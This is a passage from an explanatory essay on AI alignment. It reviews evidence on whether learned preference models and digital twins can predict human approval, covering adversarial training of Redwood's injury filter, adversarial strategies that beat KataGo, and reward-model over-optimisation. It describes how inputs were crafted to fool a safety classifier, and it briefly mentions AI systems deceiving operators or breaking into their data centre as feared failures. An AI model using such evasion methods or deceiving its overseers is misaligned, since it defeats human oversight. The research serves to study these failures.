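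Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, asked how many human participants the twins could replace. They reconstructed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. After they removed the average effect of each experimental condition, leaving only the differences between individuals, the median correlation between twins and people was 0.028. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects willingness to take risks, the twins reproduced the average effect quite well (0.94 standard deviations, against 0.76 for people), but the correlation between individual people and their twins was 0.003. Even in the experiment with the strongest correlation, an unlimited number of twins would have reduced the number of human participants needed by less than 7%.

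Predicting groups is easier, but a model can fail at that too. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compares models with a baseline that gives every demographic group the same central answer. The models were more accurate than the baseline in only 7 of 164 combinations tested, and the median error was about one and a half times the baseline's.

### Errors that an average conceals

The simulated twins in Twin-2K-500 were 72% accurate on average, but they were less accurate on one of the questions kept for testing. It describes a flu with a 10% chance of killing the people it affects, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but has a 5% chance of killing the person who takes it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. The twins were therefore wrong about at least 41 people in every 100, and a system that acted on their answers would have vaccinated all of those people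 against their stated wishes.

A defender of Christiano's approach could rightly reply that the system doesn't have to identify who will refuse. It only has to detect that many people do, and then it can ask. An ordinary opinion poll would provide that information, but the twins' answers didn't. In another question, about a choice between lotteries, people were fairly evenly split, but every twin picked the safer option. Similarly, a pseudo-genie that always uses the likeliest answer would never produce the objection. However, Toubia and colleagues had each twin give a single answer, and a model that reported probabilities might have shown how divided people were on these questions.

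The errors are also systematic. Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts' did, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less concern that online targeting intrudes on privacy. The twins also tended to answer factual questions correctly when their counterparts got them wrong. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. Interviews may reduce such differences between groups, since Park and colleagues found smaller gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups when the model was given an interview than when it was given only demographics.

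The bias toward technology is a problem for a system that predicts what its overseers would approve. If a hospital manager is less comfortable with automated decisions than the model estimates, it will too often predict her approval on questions where she would want to step in.

Well-known tests may make the models look more accurate than they are. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but none in a new one that Peng and colleagues designed. This is probably because the base model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. The General Social Survey is also very well known, so accuracy on it may not carry over to unpublished questions.

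High average accuracy is still evidence for part of Christiano's view. A model that scores 0.73 with no facts about a person, when random answers score 0.63, has learned a fair amount about what people generally think. That may be enough to predict that they don't want to die. But high average accuracy is much weaker evidence that a model can predict preferences fully, because that depends on unusual situations. The Twin-2K-500 participants also spent only about 15 seconds on each question, so their answers are a poor test of Arthur's task in Christiano's argument, which is to predict what Hugh would think of an action after considering it at length.

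These studies may also underestimate what a specialised predictor could do. The twins are mostly general-purpose chat models with a long prompt, and the test questions often have little to do with the material they were given. A pseudo-genie that buys hospital supplies would have data on thousands of the same manager's decisions about such purchases. Its routine predictions would probably be much better than a twin's, though the data wouldn't help much with an order unlike any earlier one.

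### Whether scale closes the gap

Adding more information about each person improves predictions less and less. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview at random, the score fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. Peng and colleagues replaced each person's full answers with a summary a tenth as long and got very similar results. In the original Twin-2K-500 tests, however, using a summary lowered accuracy by about four points. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) suggests from this mixed evidence that how researchers organise the information matters, as well as how much they keep.

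Stronger models have helped a little. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the dataset. The best correlation from any setup was 0.232, from ordinary GPT-4.1 with the randomness turned off.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues tested models on a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, which should have favoured the models because a person's party is directly relevant to the answer. Going from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4 cut the error in the average results by about half, from 44.8 to 23.3 points, but raised the individual-level correlation only from 0.190 to 0.222. That correlation rose from 0.017 to 0.111 for the Llama models and fell slightly for the Qwen models. Stronger models have come out since, so the results don't establish a limit, but they suggest that models are improving faster at predicting average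 responses than at distinguishing between individuals.

It is also possible to scale up preference models themselves. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on the replies. They trained models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters to predict which answer in each pair had more net votes, then tested them on other datasets. The results depended heavily on the kind of judgement:

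- On adversarial tests, where the worse answer is well written but contains a planted error or misses the point, predictions improved steadily with more data at every model size.
- On objective tests, such as mathematics and coding problems with a correct answer, the largest model improved steadily on all of them. The middle one (7 billion parameters) improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest didn't improve on any.
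- On subjective tests, where people or an AI judge simply chose the response they liked better, more data brought no lasting improvement at any size.

The first result supports Christiano's view. A preference model that rates polished nonsense highly is dangerous to optimise against, and this weakness shrank predictably with scale.

The team suggests that the third result arose because voters and raters partly disagree about style. With more training data, the models relied less on length and formatting, while many raters continued to favour long, heavily formatted responses. After the team adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on most subjective tests, but extra training data still didn't help, and the team doesn't explain why. Some of the plateau may also be due to the noise ceiling. The models were also trained on one group's votes and tested on another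 group's preferences, so the flat curves don't prove that subjective judgements are unlearnable.

Training on preference labels helps, but slowly. After the team trained the models further on 800,000 preference comparisons, the larger one correctly predicted users' votes between chatbots 68.9% of the time and the smaller one 66.8%. Making the model ten times larger raised accuracy by about 2 points on this task, compared with 9 points on a test of picking correct answers to exam questions.

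Voters usually prefer the longer of two answers, and the model learned this almost at once. Early in training, it was right 82% of the time when the longer answer had won but only 57% of the time when the shorter one had. The second figure then rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further gain of a few points required about twice as many examples as all the training before it. Shorter answers that win are not rare, so an objection that comes up once in a thousand orders would presumably be much harder to learn.

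### Reasons the model cannot see

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as her income, her mood or how she read the instructions. A digital twin is an attempt to add this context to the input, but the weak correlations suggest that most of it remains hidden even after 500 questions.

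Hidden context adds noise and also affects how a preference model ranks options. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard preference model trained on pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options is equally common.

Suppose a clinic is deciding whether to send patients their test results as a full report, a short summary or a standard leaflet. Sixty percent of patients like detail and 40 percent find it stressful, but the model has no data on which kind of patient made each comparison. Satisfaction is measured from 0 to 10, and each patient always picks the option that would satisfy her more.

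| | Full report | Short summary | Leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of the 60 who like detail | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Satisfaction of the 40 who find it stressful | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Average satisfaction | 7.6 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Average chance of winning a comparison | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Score the model learns | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

The full report has by far the highest average satisfaction, and 60% of patients prefer it to each of the other options. Every patient prefers the summary to the leaflet, so the summary wins an average of (40% + 100%)/2, or 70%, of its comparisons, while the report wins 60%. The model therefore ranks the summary first. With the model's scores, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 42% of patients prefer the report to the summary, when 60% do. More labels would not correct this error, but leaving out the leaflet would, even though the leaflet is nobody's first choice.

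The same rule can also work against a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A model trained on users' comparisons learns to leave the grant out, so the other students miss information they badly need because it mildly annoys the majority.

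A better algorithm can't fully solve the problem, because comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60 patients who like detail would rate the report only 5, and the other 40 would find it so distressing that they'd rate it 0. Every comparison would come out the same, but the report's average would drop to 3.0 and the summary would be the best choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The standard model does get that ranking right when hidden context affects every option in the same random way, as ordinary carelessness might, but it can get it wrong when people differ systematically about particular options.

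Their remedy is to have the model learn a range of possible scores for each option, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot responses in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. An ordinary preference model scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One version of the new model, which judged each response by the low end of its range, did so on 13%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts fell only slightly, from 68% to 66%.

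A pseudo-genie needs this kind of warning to determine when to ask, but the warning depends on disagreement already in the labels. In Yudkowsky's barrel example, the first nine labels all agree, so a model that learns ranges would have no more basis than an ordinary one for predicting a different tenth label.

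## A classifier for injuries: trying to remove the last errors

Digital twins make so many mistakes that a few hundred questions are enough to reveal them. In 2018, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about much rarer errors, those that remain when a model gets almost everything right. Yudkowsky thought nobody would remove them in time. Christiano thought retraining would fix most of them and a wide safety margin could make the rest harmless.

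They were arguing about gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which adjusts the network's internal numbers in many small steps to reduce the training penalty. Yudkowsky expected the trained network to match people's labels mostly but not exactly. It would have what he called "weird squiggles", irregular errors on inputs that look just like ordinary training examples. Image classifiers already had such errors. A researcher could alter a photo of a panda so slightly that people saw no change, and the network would classify it as another animal. Yudkowsky didn't think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove these errors.

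He also expected capable systems to run into these errors often. Any plan that achieves a difficult goal is strange compared with a random plan, so a system that searches hard for good plans will keep producing inputs unlike the training examples.

Yudkowsky pointed to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. He said that if Christiano were right about how smoothly training goes, the method would have worked at the first attempt and become stable within six months. Christiano replied that it had worked the night its inventor thought of it, and that its later instabilities were the ones people would expect in theory. He would be content if alignment went the same way. He thought there was at least a one in three chance that alignment methods, once they worked, would keep working as AI systems grew, and he thought Yudkowsky was over 90% sure that they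 wouldn't.

### What retraining can guarantee

Christiano said he didn't really know what Yudkowsky meant by squiggles. A network may do badly on data unlike its training data, but people can label the new data and retrain it, including on any weird inputs the system itself produces. He thought neural networks so far had behaved as if they had an online regret bound, a limit on how much worse a learner does in total than the best rule available to it.

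A textbook example shows how such a limit can exist. Suppose a learner starts with about a million candidate rules (2^20), one of which is always right. For each new case, it gives the answer that most of the remaining rules give, then sees the correct answer and discards every rule that was wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner can make at most 20 mistakes, even if an adversary chooses the cases.

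The guarantee doesn't limit when those mistakes happen. The learner could make 19 in the first week and the last one ten years later, on the most important case it ever handles. The proof alone also gives a limit too high to be useful for large models. A network with 300 million internal numbers of 16 bits each has up to 2^4,800,000,000 possible settings, so the same argument would allow 4.8 billion mistakes. Real networks learn much faster, which is why Christiano appealed to experience.

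Another participant asked what happens if a model's error bound still allows 1,000 more errors, since it could then answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly. Christiano agreed, and said that people would then have to ask 1,001 times, which would still be a tiny part of the training. That is a fair answer for errors that can safely happen 1,000 times in a laboratory. But he conceded that a system could do arbitrarily badly after its release until someone retrained it, and that after a catastrophe it would generally be too late to retrain it.

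Christiano's way around this was to apply the guarantee to testing. One model would search repeatedly for inputs on which another model behaves disastrously. If the searching model fails in 10% of its attempts, the developers lose 10% of their tests, but this doesn't make the model under test fail on 10% of its inputs. The approach works only if a model can learn to find such inputs reasonably well. He thought "we are just screwed anyway" if it can't.

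### A safety margin around catastrophe

Retraining doesn't help if the model's first serious error is to dismantle the process that would have corrected it. Christiano considered this the harder problem, but he didn't think solving it required an exact match to human judgement. He wanted a model that never fails in a way people can't recover from, and such a model can be very cautious. A hospital's purchasing system could block every order that might conceivably harm a patient, along with many harmless ones, without predicting exactly which orders the manager would reject. Christiano hoped that leaving this margin of safety wouldn't make a model much worse at its job, and that training could distinguish models that leave one from models that don't.

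Another participant replied that this seemed incompatible with using AI for a big task such as helping to prevent nuclear war. Developers can split such a task into many small decisions and have several copies of a system vote on each one. If 101 copies each err independently 10% of the time, the majority will almost never be wrong. But copies that share a faulty model of the world will tend to make the same errors, which voting can't correct. On this view, avoiding catastrophe isn't a bounded part of the task, because it depends on all of the system's reasoning.

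A related objection was that the value of a decision often depends on other decisions. For example, one wrong character can crash a computer program even if all the others are correct. Christiano answered that every decision-maker faces this difficulty, and that he was trying to prevent a particular class of failures, not to guarantee the best outcome.

The objection seems right about harms that can't be seen in any single decision, such as a slow reduction in how many orders the manager reviews. Even a filter with a very wide margin may allow each step. A wide margin is much more promising for harms that someone can recognise from one proposed action.

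### Three rounds of adversarial training

Christiano later proposed an experiment on recognisable harms. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation on whose board he sat, tried to build a filter for a story-writing program that would block any sentence in which a character gets hurt. He hoped the filter would reach ten to thirty nines of reliability, rather than just 99.99%. Yudkowsky liked the project too. MIRI (2021), the institute where he worked, published his comments before the results came out. He said that for once he couldn't predict a study's results from its description. He expected the basic filter to work, but wondered whether people would always be able to fool it after retraining, and how many harmless sentences it would have to block to catch all the harmful ones.

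In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave a story program three sentences of fan fiction, and it wrote a fourth. A separate network, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced a physical injury. The team chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them easily. Contractors labelled 166,210 examples for the first version of the classifier, and the team counted every "unsure" as an injury to make the classifier more cautious.

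The team then improved the classifier by adversarial training, which means finding inputs that a model gets wrong and adding them to its training data. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier labelled safe. In the second, a language model paraphrased those passages to produce more. In the third, contractors wrote new ones with the help of software. The three rounds produced 18,910 labelled examples, and the team removed the same number of ordinary ones so that every version of the classifier trained on the same number of examples.

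| | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in a random sample | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless sentences blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| How often raters preferred the filtered text (50% means no difference) | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Average time for a contractor to find a miss unaided | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with software help | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

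The results support Christiano's hope for a safety margin that sacrifices little quality. The filter blocked any sentence with more than about a 0.18% estimated chance of injury. It therefore rejected over half of what the story program proposed, yet raters hardly noticed a difference in quality. But a story can continue in many harmless ways, so little is lost by discarding one sentence and trying another. A hospital that needs morphine can't replace a suspicious morphine order with an order for bandages. Ziegler and colleagues say that further tests would be needed to learn whether such strict filtering works as well on other tasks.

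Adversarial training didn't remove the classifier's remaining errors on ordinary text. The classifier missed two injuries before the training and two after it. With so few misses, it's hard to tell whether the training helped. If it had halved the true rate, from two misses per test to one, the final classifier would still have had about a one in four chance of missing two or more. A single wrong label also matters at this level of accuracy, so two people labelled each passage and a third settled any disagreement.

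After the training, contractors took about twice as long to find a miss, but they could still find them. Later versions caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier ones. Passages that fooled the final version usually fooled the earlier ones too, which suggests that the training fixed old weaknesses without creating many new ones. The misses also became less blatant. Of the ten that one researcher rated for the first version, the worst involved a lost hand. The worst for the final version only implied that a character's father had died earlier.

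The researchers could still find blatant misses when they looked for them. After the paper came out, one of them spent about 40 minutes writing a peaceful garden scene that ends with a man's eyes exploding and him dying instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the scene through. Christiano's strong claim depends on avoiding errors this obvious, but the classifier made this one after three rounds of training meant to prevent them.

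Redwood later said that its first announcement of the results had been too positive. The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, and it fell well short. But it didn't see this as proof that adversarial training fails, because it had found several mistakes in its own work. For example, most of the contractors' examples were borderline, so the classifier had few blatant ones to learn from. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the last set of examples, so contractors could use the same trick many times.

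Worse, the small network had barely learned from those examples. With a 50% threshold for predicting injury, the classifier labelled more than 99% of the held-out passages from the third round harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious. The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from recognising signs of the contractors' writing and giving passages with those signs higher estimates of injury.

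Christiano's 2018 prediction about adversarial training applied only with enough data and a large enough network. This experiment had neither, so it is weak evidence about whether he was right. It is better evidence about how much work such a filter takes, since a capable team with a narrow task and about 19,000 adversarial examples didn't succeed.

Redwood also thought it had chosen the wrong kind of failure. Its classifier failed whenever it didn't recognise that a passage described an injury. The disasters that worried the team most, such as an AI system breaking into its own data centre and deceiving its operators, take great skill, and a system can avoid them by not attempting them. That is a good reason to expect deliberate harm to be easier to prevent than the experiment suggests, but it is less reassuring for a pseudo-genie, which can do harm just by failing to recognise what a person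 would have objected to.

### Three million tests without a failure

Suppose a developer wants to show that a filter fails less than once in a million cases. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5% when p is one in a million:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3,000,000

The developer therefore needs about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million tests in total, with no second failure. If the developer repairs the filter after a failure, the count starts again, because the old tests were of a different filter.

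Redwood estimated that labelling 30,000 examples would cost about $10,000. At that price, the three million needed to check for a failure rate of one in a million would cost about $1 million, which a large company could afford. But that rate isn't very safe for a system that acts often. At 1,000 decisions an hour, the system would fail about nine times a year. Checking for ten nines (one failure in 10 billion), the low end of what Christiano hoped for, would take about 30 billion tests and $10 billion.

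The garden scene shows how important it is to test the filter on the kinds of situations it will meet in use. On random text, the first version of the classifier missed an injury in about one of every 50,000 passages, so finding a miss by chance would have cost thousands of dollars in labels. A contractor using the software found one in 13 minutes. If something in the system or its surroundings searches for the filter's errors, the failure rate on random text is a poor predictor of how often the filter will fail.

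*A list of core AI safety problems* concludes that testing some situations can never rule out failures in the others, and that only an argument covering every situation can. It proposes proving mathematically what a network will do, but concedes that in practice the proofs would only put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Researchers can already prove some properties of neural networks. To prove that a filter catches every injury, though, someone would first have to define an injury mathematically. Nobody knows how to do that, which is why people train classifiers on labels.

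### Superhuman Go programs with simple weaknesses

After Redwood published the garden scene, a reader showed it to GPT-3, a much larger language model. GPT-3 missed the injury when the reader simply asked about it, but found it when told to go through the text step by step. Redwood replied that this was unsurprising because its researcher had written the scene to fool a different network. The important question is how hard it would be to find new errors in the larger model.

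Programs that play the board game Go can help show whether great ability removes such errors, because the best ones play far better than any human. But earlier work had found a strategy that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games, even though the strategy loses to human amateurs. The opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the opponent captures it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix this. They expected Go to be an easy case, because an opponent can only make legal moves and defending against tricks doesn't conflict with playing well in general.

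| Defence | Original strategy's wins | Newly trained opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-made positions with rings | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of training against new opponents | a few percent at most | 90% |
| A different type of network, with no special practice | 2.5% | 78% |

Training the new opponent that beat the first defence took 8% as much computing power as training the program it defeated, and training the one that beat the second took 26%. Most of the reliable strategies were still variations on the ring that changed its size or the stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences and can defend against every version, but the programs had to learn to defend against each one almost from scratch.

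This is good evidence for part of what Yudkowsky said in 2018. Neither superhuman ability nor training on many examples of the error removed an error that a beginner can learn to avoid. In February 2024, KataGo's developer tried something close to Christiano's advice to keep retraining, adding positions from the newest attacks to the training data. By May, Tseng and colleagues had a new opponent that won 56% of its games against the updated program, even when the program examined 65,536 positions before each move.

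Some evidence also supports Christiano's side. Defending against any particular strategy took little computing power, and in the nine-round experiment the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. The errors also became harder to exploit. One new opponent beat the final program in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program, if someone finds a way to generate them with less computing power.

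Go is also a poor test of the safety margin. A story filter can reject a sentence that looks slightly dangerous, and a purchasing system can stop and ask the manager, but a Go program has to keep playing and can't ask whether a ring is safe. The programs also learned by playing against themselves, not from human labels. The results therefore count more against the idea that capable networks stop making such errors on their own than against a cautious system that asks when unsure.

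### Whether the errors are irregular

In 2025, writers online again debated what these errors look like. An essay first argued that a trained system could take any number of strange forms that all pass its designers' tests equally well. A critic replied that this ignores how neural networks learn. Many more settings of a network's internal numbers produce a given simple function than a given complicated one, so gradient descent tends to find a simple function that fits the data. On this view, the main danger is that people choose the wrong data, not that training adds random oddities to what the data imply.

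A defender of the essay answered that several simple functions may fit the same data, and that a function that is simple for a network may look bizarre to people. The critic largely accepted this. The two disagreed about where the difficulty of alignment lies, but the critic wasn't claiming that alignment is easy.

The Go results fit the critic's account fairly well. If the errors were random squiggles, the new opponents should have found many unrelated weaknesses, but nearly all their reliable strategies used rings. One exception was a strategy in which the program gives away two stones for no reason. KataGo's developer had suggested that the program's type of network learns to judge whether stones are safe by looking only at their immediate surroundings, a rule that works until the group is large. The third defence used another type of network and also failed, so that can't be the whole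 explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never learn how dangerous a ring can be.

If that is right, Yudkowsky correctly expected errors but was wrong to call them irregular. Regular errors are easier to study, and once researchers find one they can look for others like it. But a preference for simple functions doesn't help with his ten barrels, because after nine red barrels the simplest rule is that every barrel is red.

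The same question arises for preference models. The WorldPM models got steadily better at rejecting well-written answers with planted errors, which is encouraging, but the test answers were fixed, and nobody had written them to fool those particular models. After practising on rings, KataGo never lost to the original strategy, but it began to lose again when an opponent could train against the new version. A preference model is in a similar position when a system searches for the answer with the highest predicted score.

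## A preference model for summaries: what happens when predicted approval is maximised

A system that maximises predicted approval ends up producing outputs that its preference model misjudges, even if nobody is attacking it. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Christiano measured how much damage this does, in the work on Reddit summaries that produced the 65,000 comparisons.

### Better summaries, then worse ones

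Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarisers by reinforcement learning. The summariser writes a summary, the preference model scores it, and each training step makes high-scoring summaries more likely. At first this worked very well. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%.

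The preference model also did well on ordinary tests. On news articles, which it hadn't been trained on, the larger version agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of human judges preferred it 84.1% of the time. The model had one clear bias, against shorter summaries. When the edit shortened the summary, the model preferred the edited version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

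To find out how far they could push the score, the team trained a series of summarisers against an earlier version of the preference model, each with more optimisation than the last. Labelers then compared the results with the Reddit users' summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred. This is called over-optimisation, where pushing a predicted score too high lowers the true quality it stands for.

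The accuracy figures did not predict this, because they were measured on summaries like those in the training distribution, and a heavily optimised summariser writes different ones. The same thing happens sooner with cruder measures such as ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked after less optimisation against ROUGE than against the preference models. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitating models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the models trained with human feedback. On those same summaries, the preference models agreed with labelers 62% of the time.

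Maximising predicted approval produced some bad summaries, which fits Christiano's claim that mispredictions are ordinary mistakes. Anyone who read the summaries could see that they had got worse, but someone had to read them, because the predicted score made them look better. A pseudo-genie that checked its work only against predicted approval would miss the problem. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a recurring pattern in such training runs, in which the training score keeps rising while other evaluations peak and then decline.

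The team labelled the system's strange new outputs and retrained, as Christiano had recommended in 2018. The data for the final preference model included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from systems trained against the previous preference model. The team also penalised the summariser for departing too far from its initial behaviour.

### Measuring the distance from the starting model

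The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If P(x) is the probability that the trained model writes x, and Q(x) is the probability that the starting model does, then

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Suppose the starting model ends half its summaries with a question, the trained model ends 90% of them that way, and the two are otherwise the same. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The unit is the nat. Two identical models have a divergence of zero, and it becomes infinite if the trained model ever writes something that the starting model never would.

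During training, the summariser maximises its score minus a constant times this divergence. Stiennon and colleagues' final summarisers were 14 to 18 nats from their starting points, while one over-optimised summariser was 250 nats away.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimise a score and needs no further training. The model writes n summaries and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting divergence from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 nats for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000, so a large divergence requires a huge number of samples.

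### A large model in place of people

Asking people to judge every stage of every training run is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a model in place of people. They took a preference model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons it labelled to train smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a language model against each one. Since the gold model could score any output at very little cost, they could track the gold score throughout optimisation as it rose and then fell.

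Two formulas fit the results. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and R is the average gain in gold score over the starting model:

Best of n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the preference model. Roughly, a is how fast quality rises at first, and b is how fast the model's errors reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then checked it on a run with n up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the results used to choose it.

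The first formula's curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where its height is a²/(4b). With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5 and its height is 1.25.

| Samples to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
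| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

With these constants, most of the gain comes from the first hundred or so samples. A system would have to draw 200 billion to lose all of that gain, so it is hard to do much harm by sampling alone.

In reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, which are also made-up values, the peak is at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats, and the gain falls to zero at about 55 nats. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Comparing the two methods at the same divergence is also misleading, since reinforcement learning needs far more divergence to make the same progress.

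Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate preference model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model isn't a person. One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers, by the small model's score, was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which got a much higher score from the small model but −0.34 from the gold model. This is the expected over-optimisation. But the best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles, and the gold model scored it at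 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment measures how far a small model's scores depart from a large model's. It doesn't measure the large model's errors, or cover cases where people approve of something they don't really want.

### What moves the peak

Larger preference models were harder to over-optimise. As they grew, b fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In the example above, halving b to 0.1 would double the gain at the peak, to 2.5, and move the peak out to 25 nats. Gao and colleagues also optimised a language model five times larger, expecting optimisation to exploit the preference model's errors sooner, but the true score peaked at almost the same distance. They tested only two sizes, however.

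More labels helped too, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, the preference models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for how the amount of data affects the curve.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) assume that the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution and that each response is independent of the others. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, so the labels can't help identify a good response outside that group. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, which is 3.7 for a thousand draws and 5.3 for a million. The true gain therefore grows at best with the square root of the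 smaller of ln M and the KL divergence.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gain, while a straight line explained 48% to 57%. For their smallest preference model, an ordinary logarithm fit about as well as its square root, so the exact form is uncertain. Either way, the returns diminish fast. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), increasing the comparisons from 300,000 to 300 million would raise it by about 24%. The rule also implies that developers can optimise only a little harder each time they multiply their labels.

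Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with random noise that changed a third of the labels, and the pattern stayed the same. This is encouraging for supervised learning because it suggests that raters' random errors average out. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that real raters' inconsistencies are often biased in one direction, and errors of that kind don't average out.

Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting a run into k rounds, and retraining on fresh labels before each one, would raise the final gain by b·d·ln k. In the reinforcement learning example, a single run has lost all its gains by d = 7.4, but four rounds covering the same distance would end with a gain of about 5. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and they didn't test either assumption. The result can't hold for an unlimited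 number of rounds, but it suggests that following Christiano's advice would help a lot when the errors are of this gradual kind.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

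### One bad plan in a million

These curves are averages over many prompts, but the fear in the 2015 exchange was about single disastrous plans. Suppose a system chooses among a million plans, each with a true value between 0 and 1. Its predictor is right about 999,999 of them but rates the last one, whose true value is 0, above all the others. The predictor's average error on randomly drawn plans is only about 0.000001, yet a search over all million plans picks the bad one every time.

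Alignment researchers use "regret" to mean how much worse the chosen plan is than the best available one, by the true standard. In the example, the regret is as high as it can be even though the error is almost zero. If the average error is ε, and every plan makes up at least a share q of the training distribution, the regret can't exceed ε/q. With a million equally common plans, guaranteeing regret below 0.01 requires an average error below 0.00000001. A fifty-word summary drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^200 possible versions, so the guarantee is useless for language. If some plan never appears in the training distribution, there is no guarantee.

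Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved general versions of both points in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. If the training distribution covers everything the system could do, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however low, there are training distributions under which a learned reward function with that error can still lead to a very bad policy. They found similar problems when a penalty keeps the system close to its starting point.

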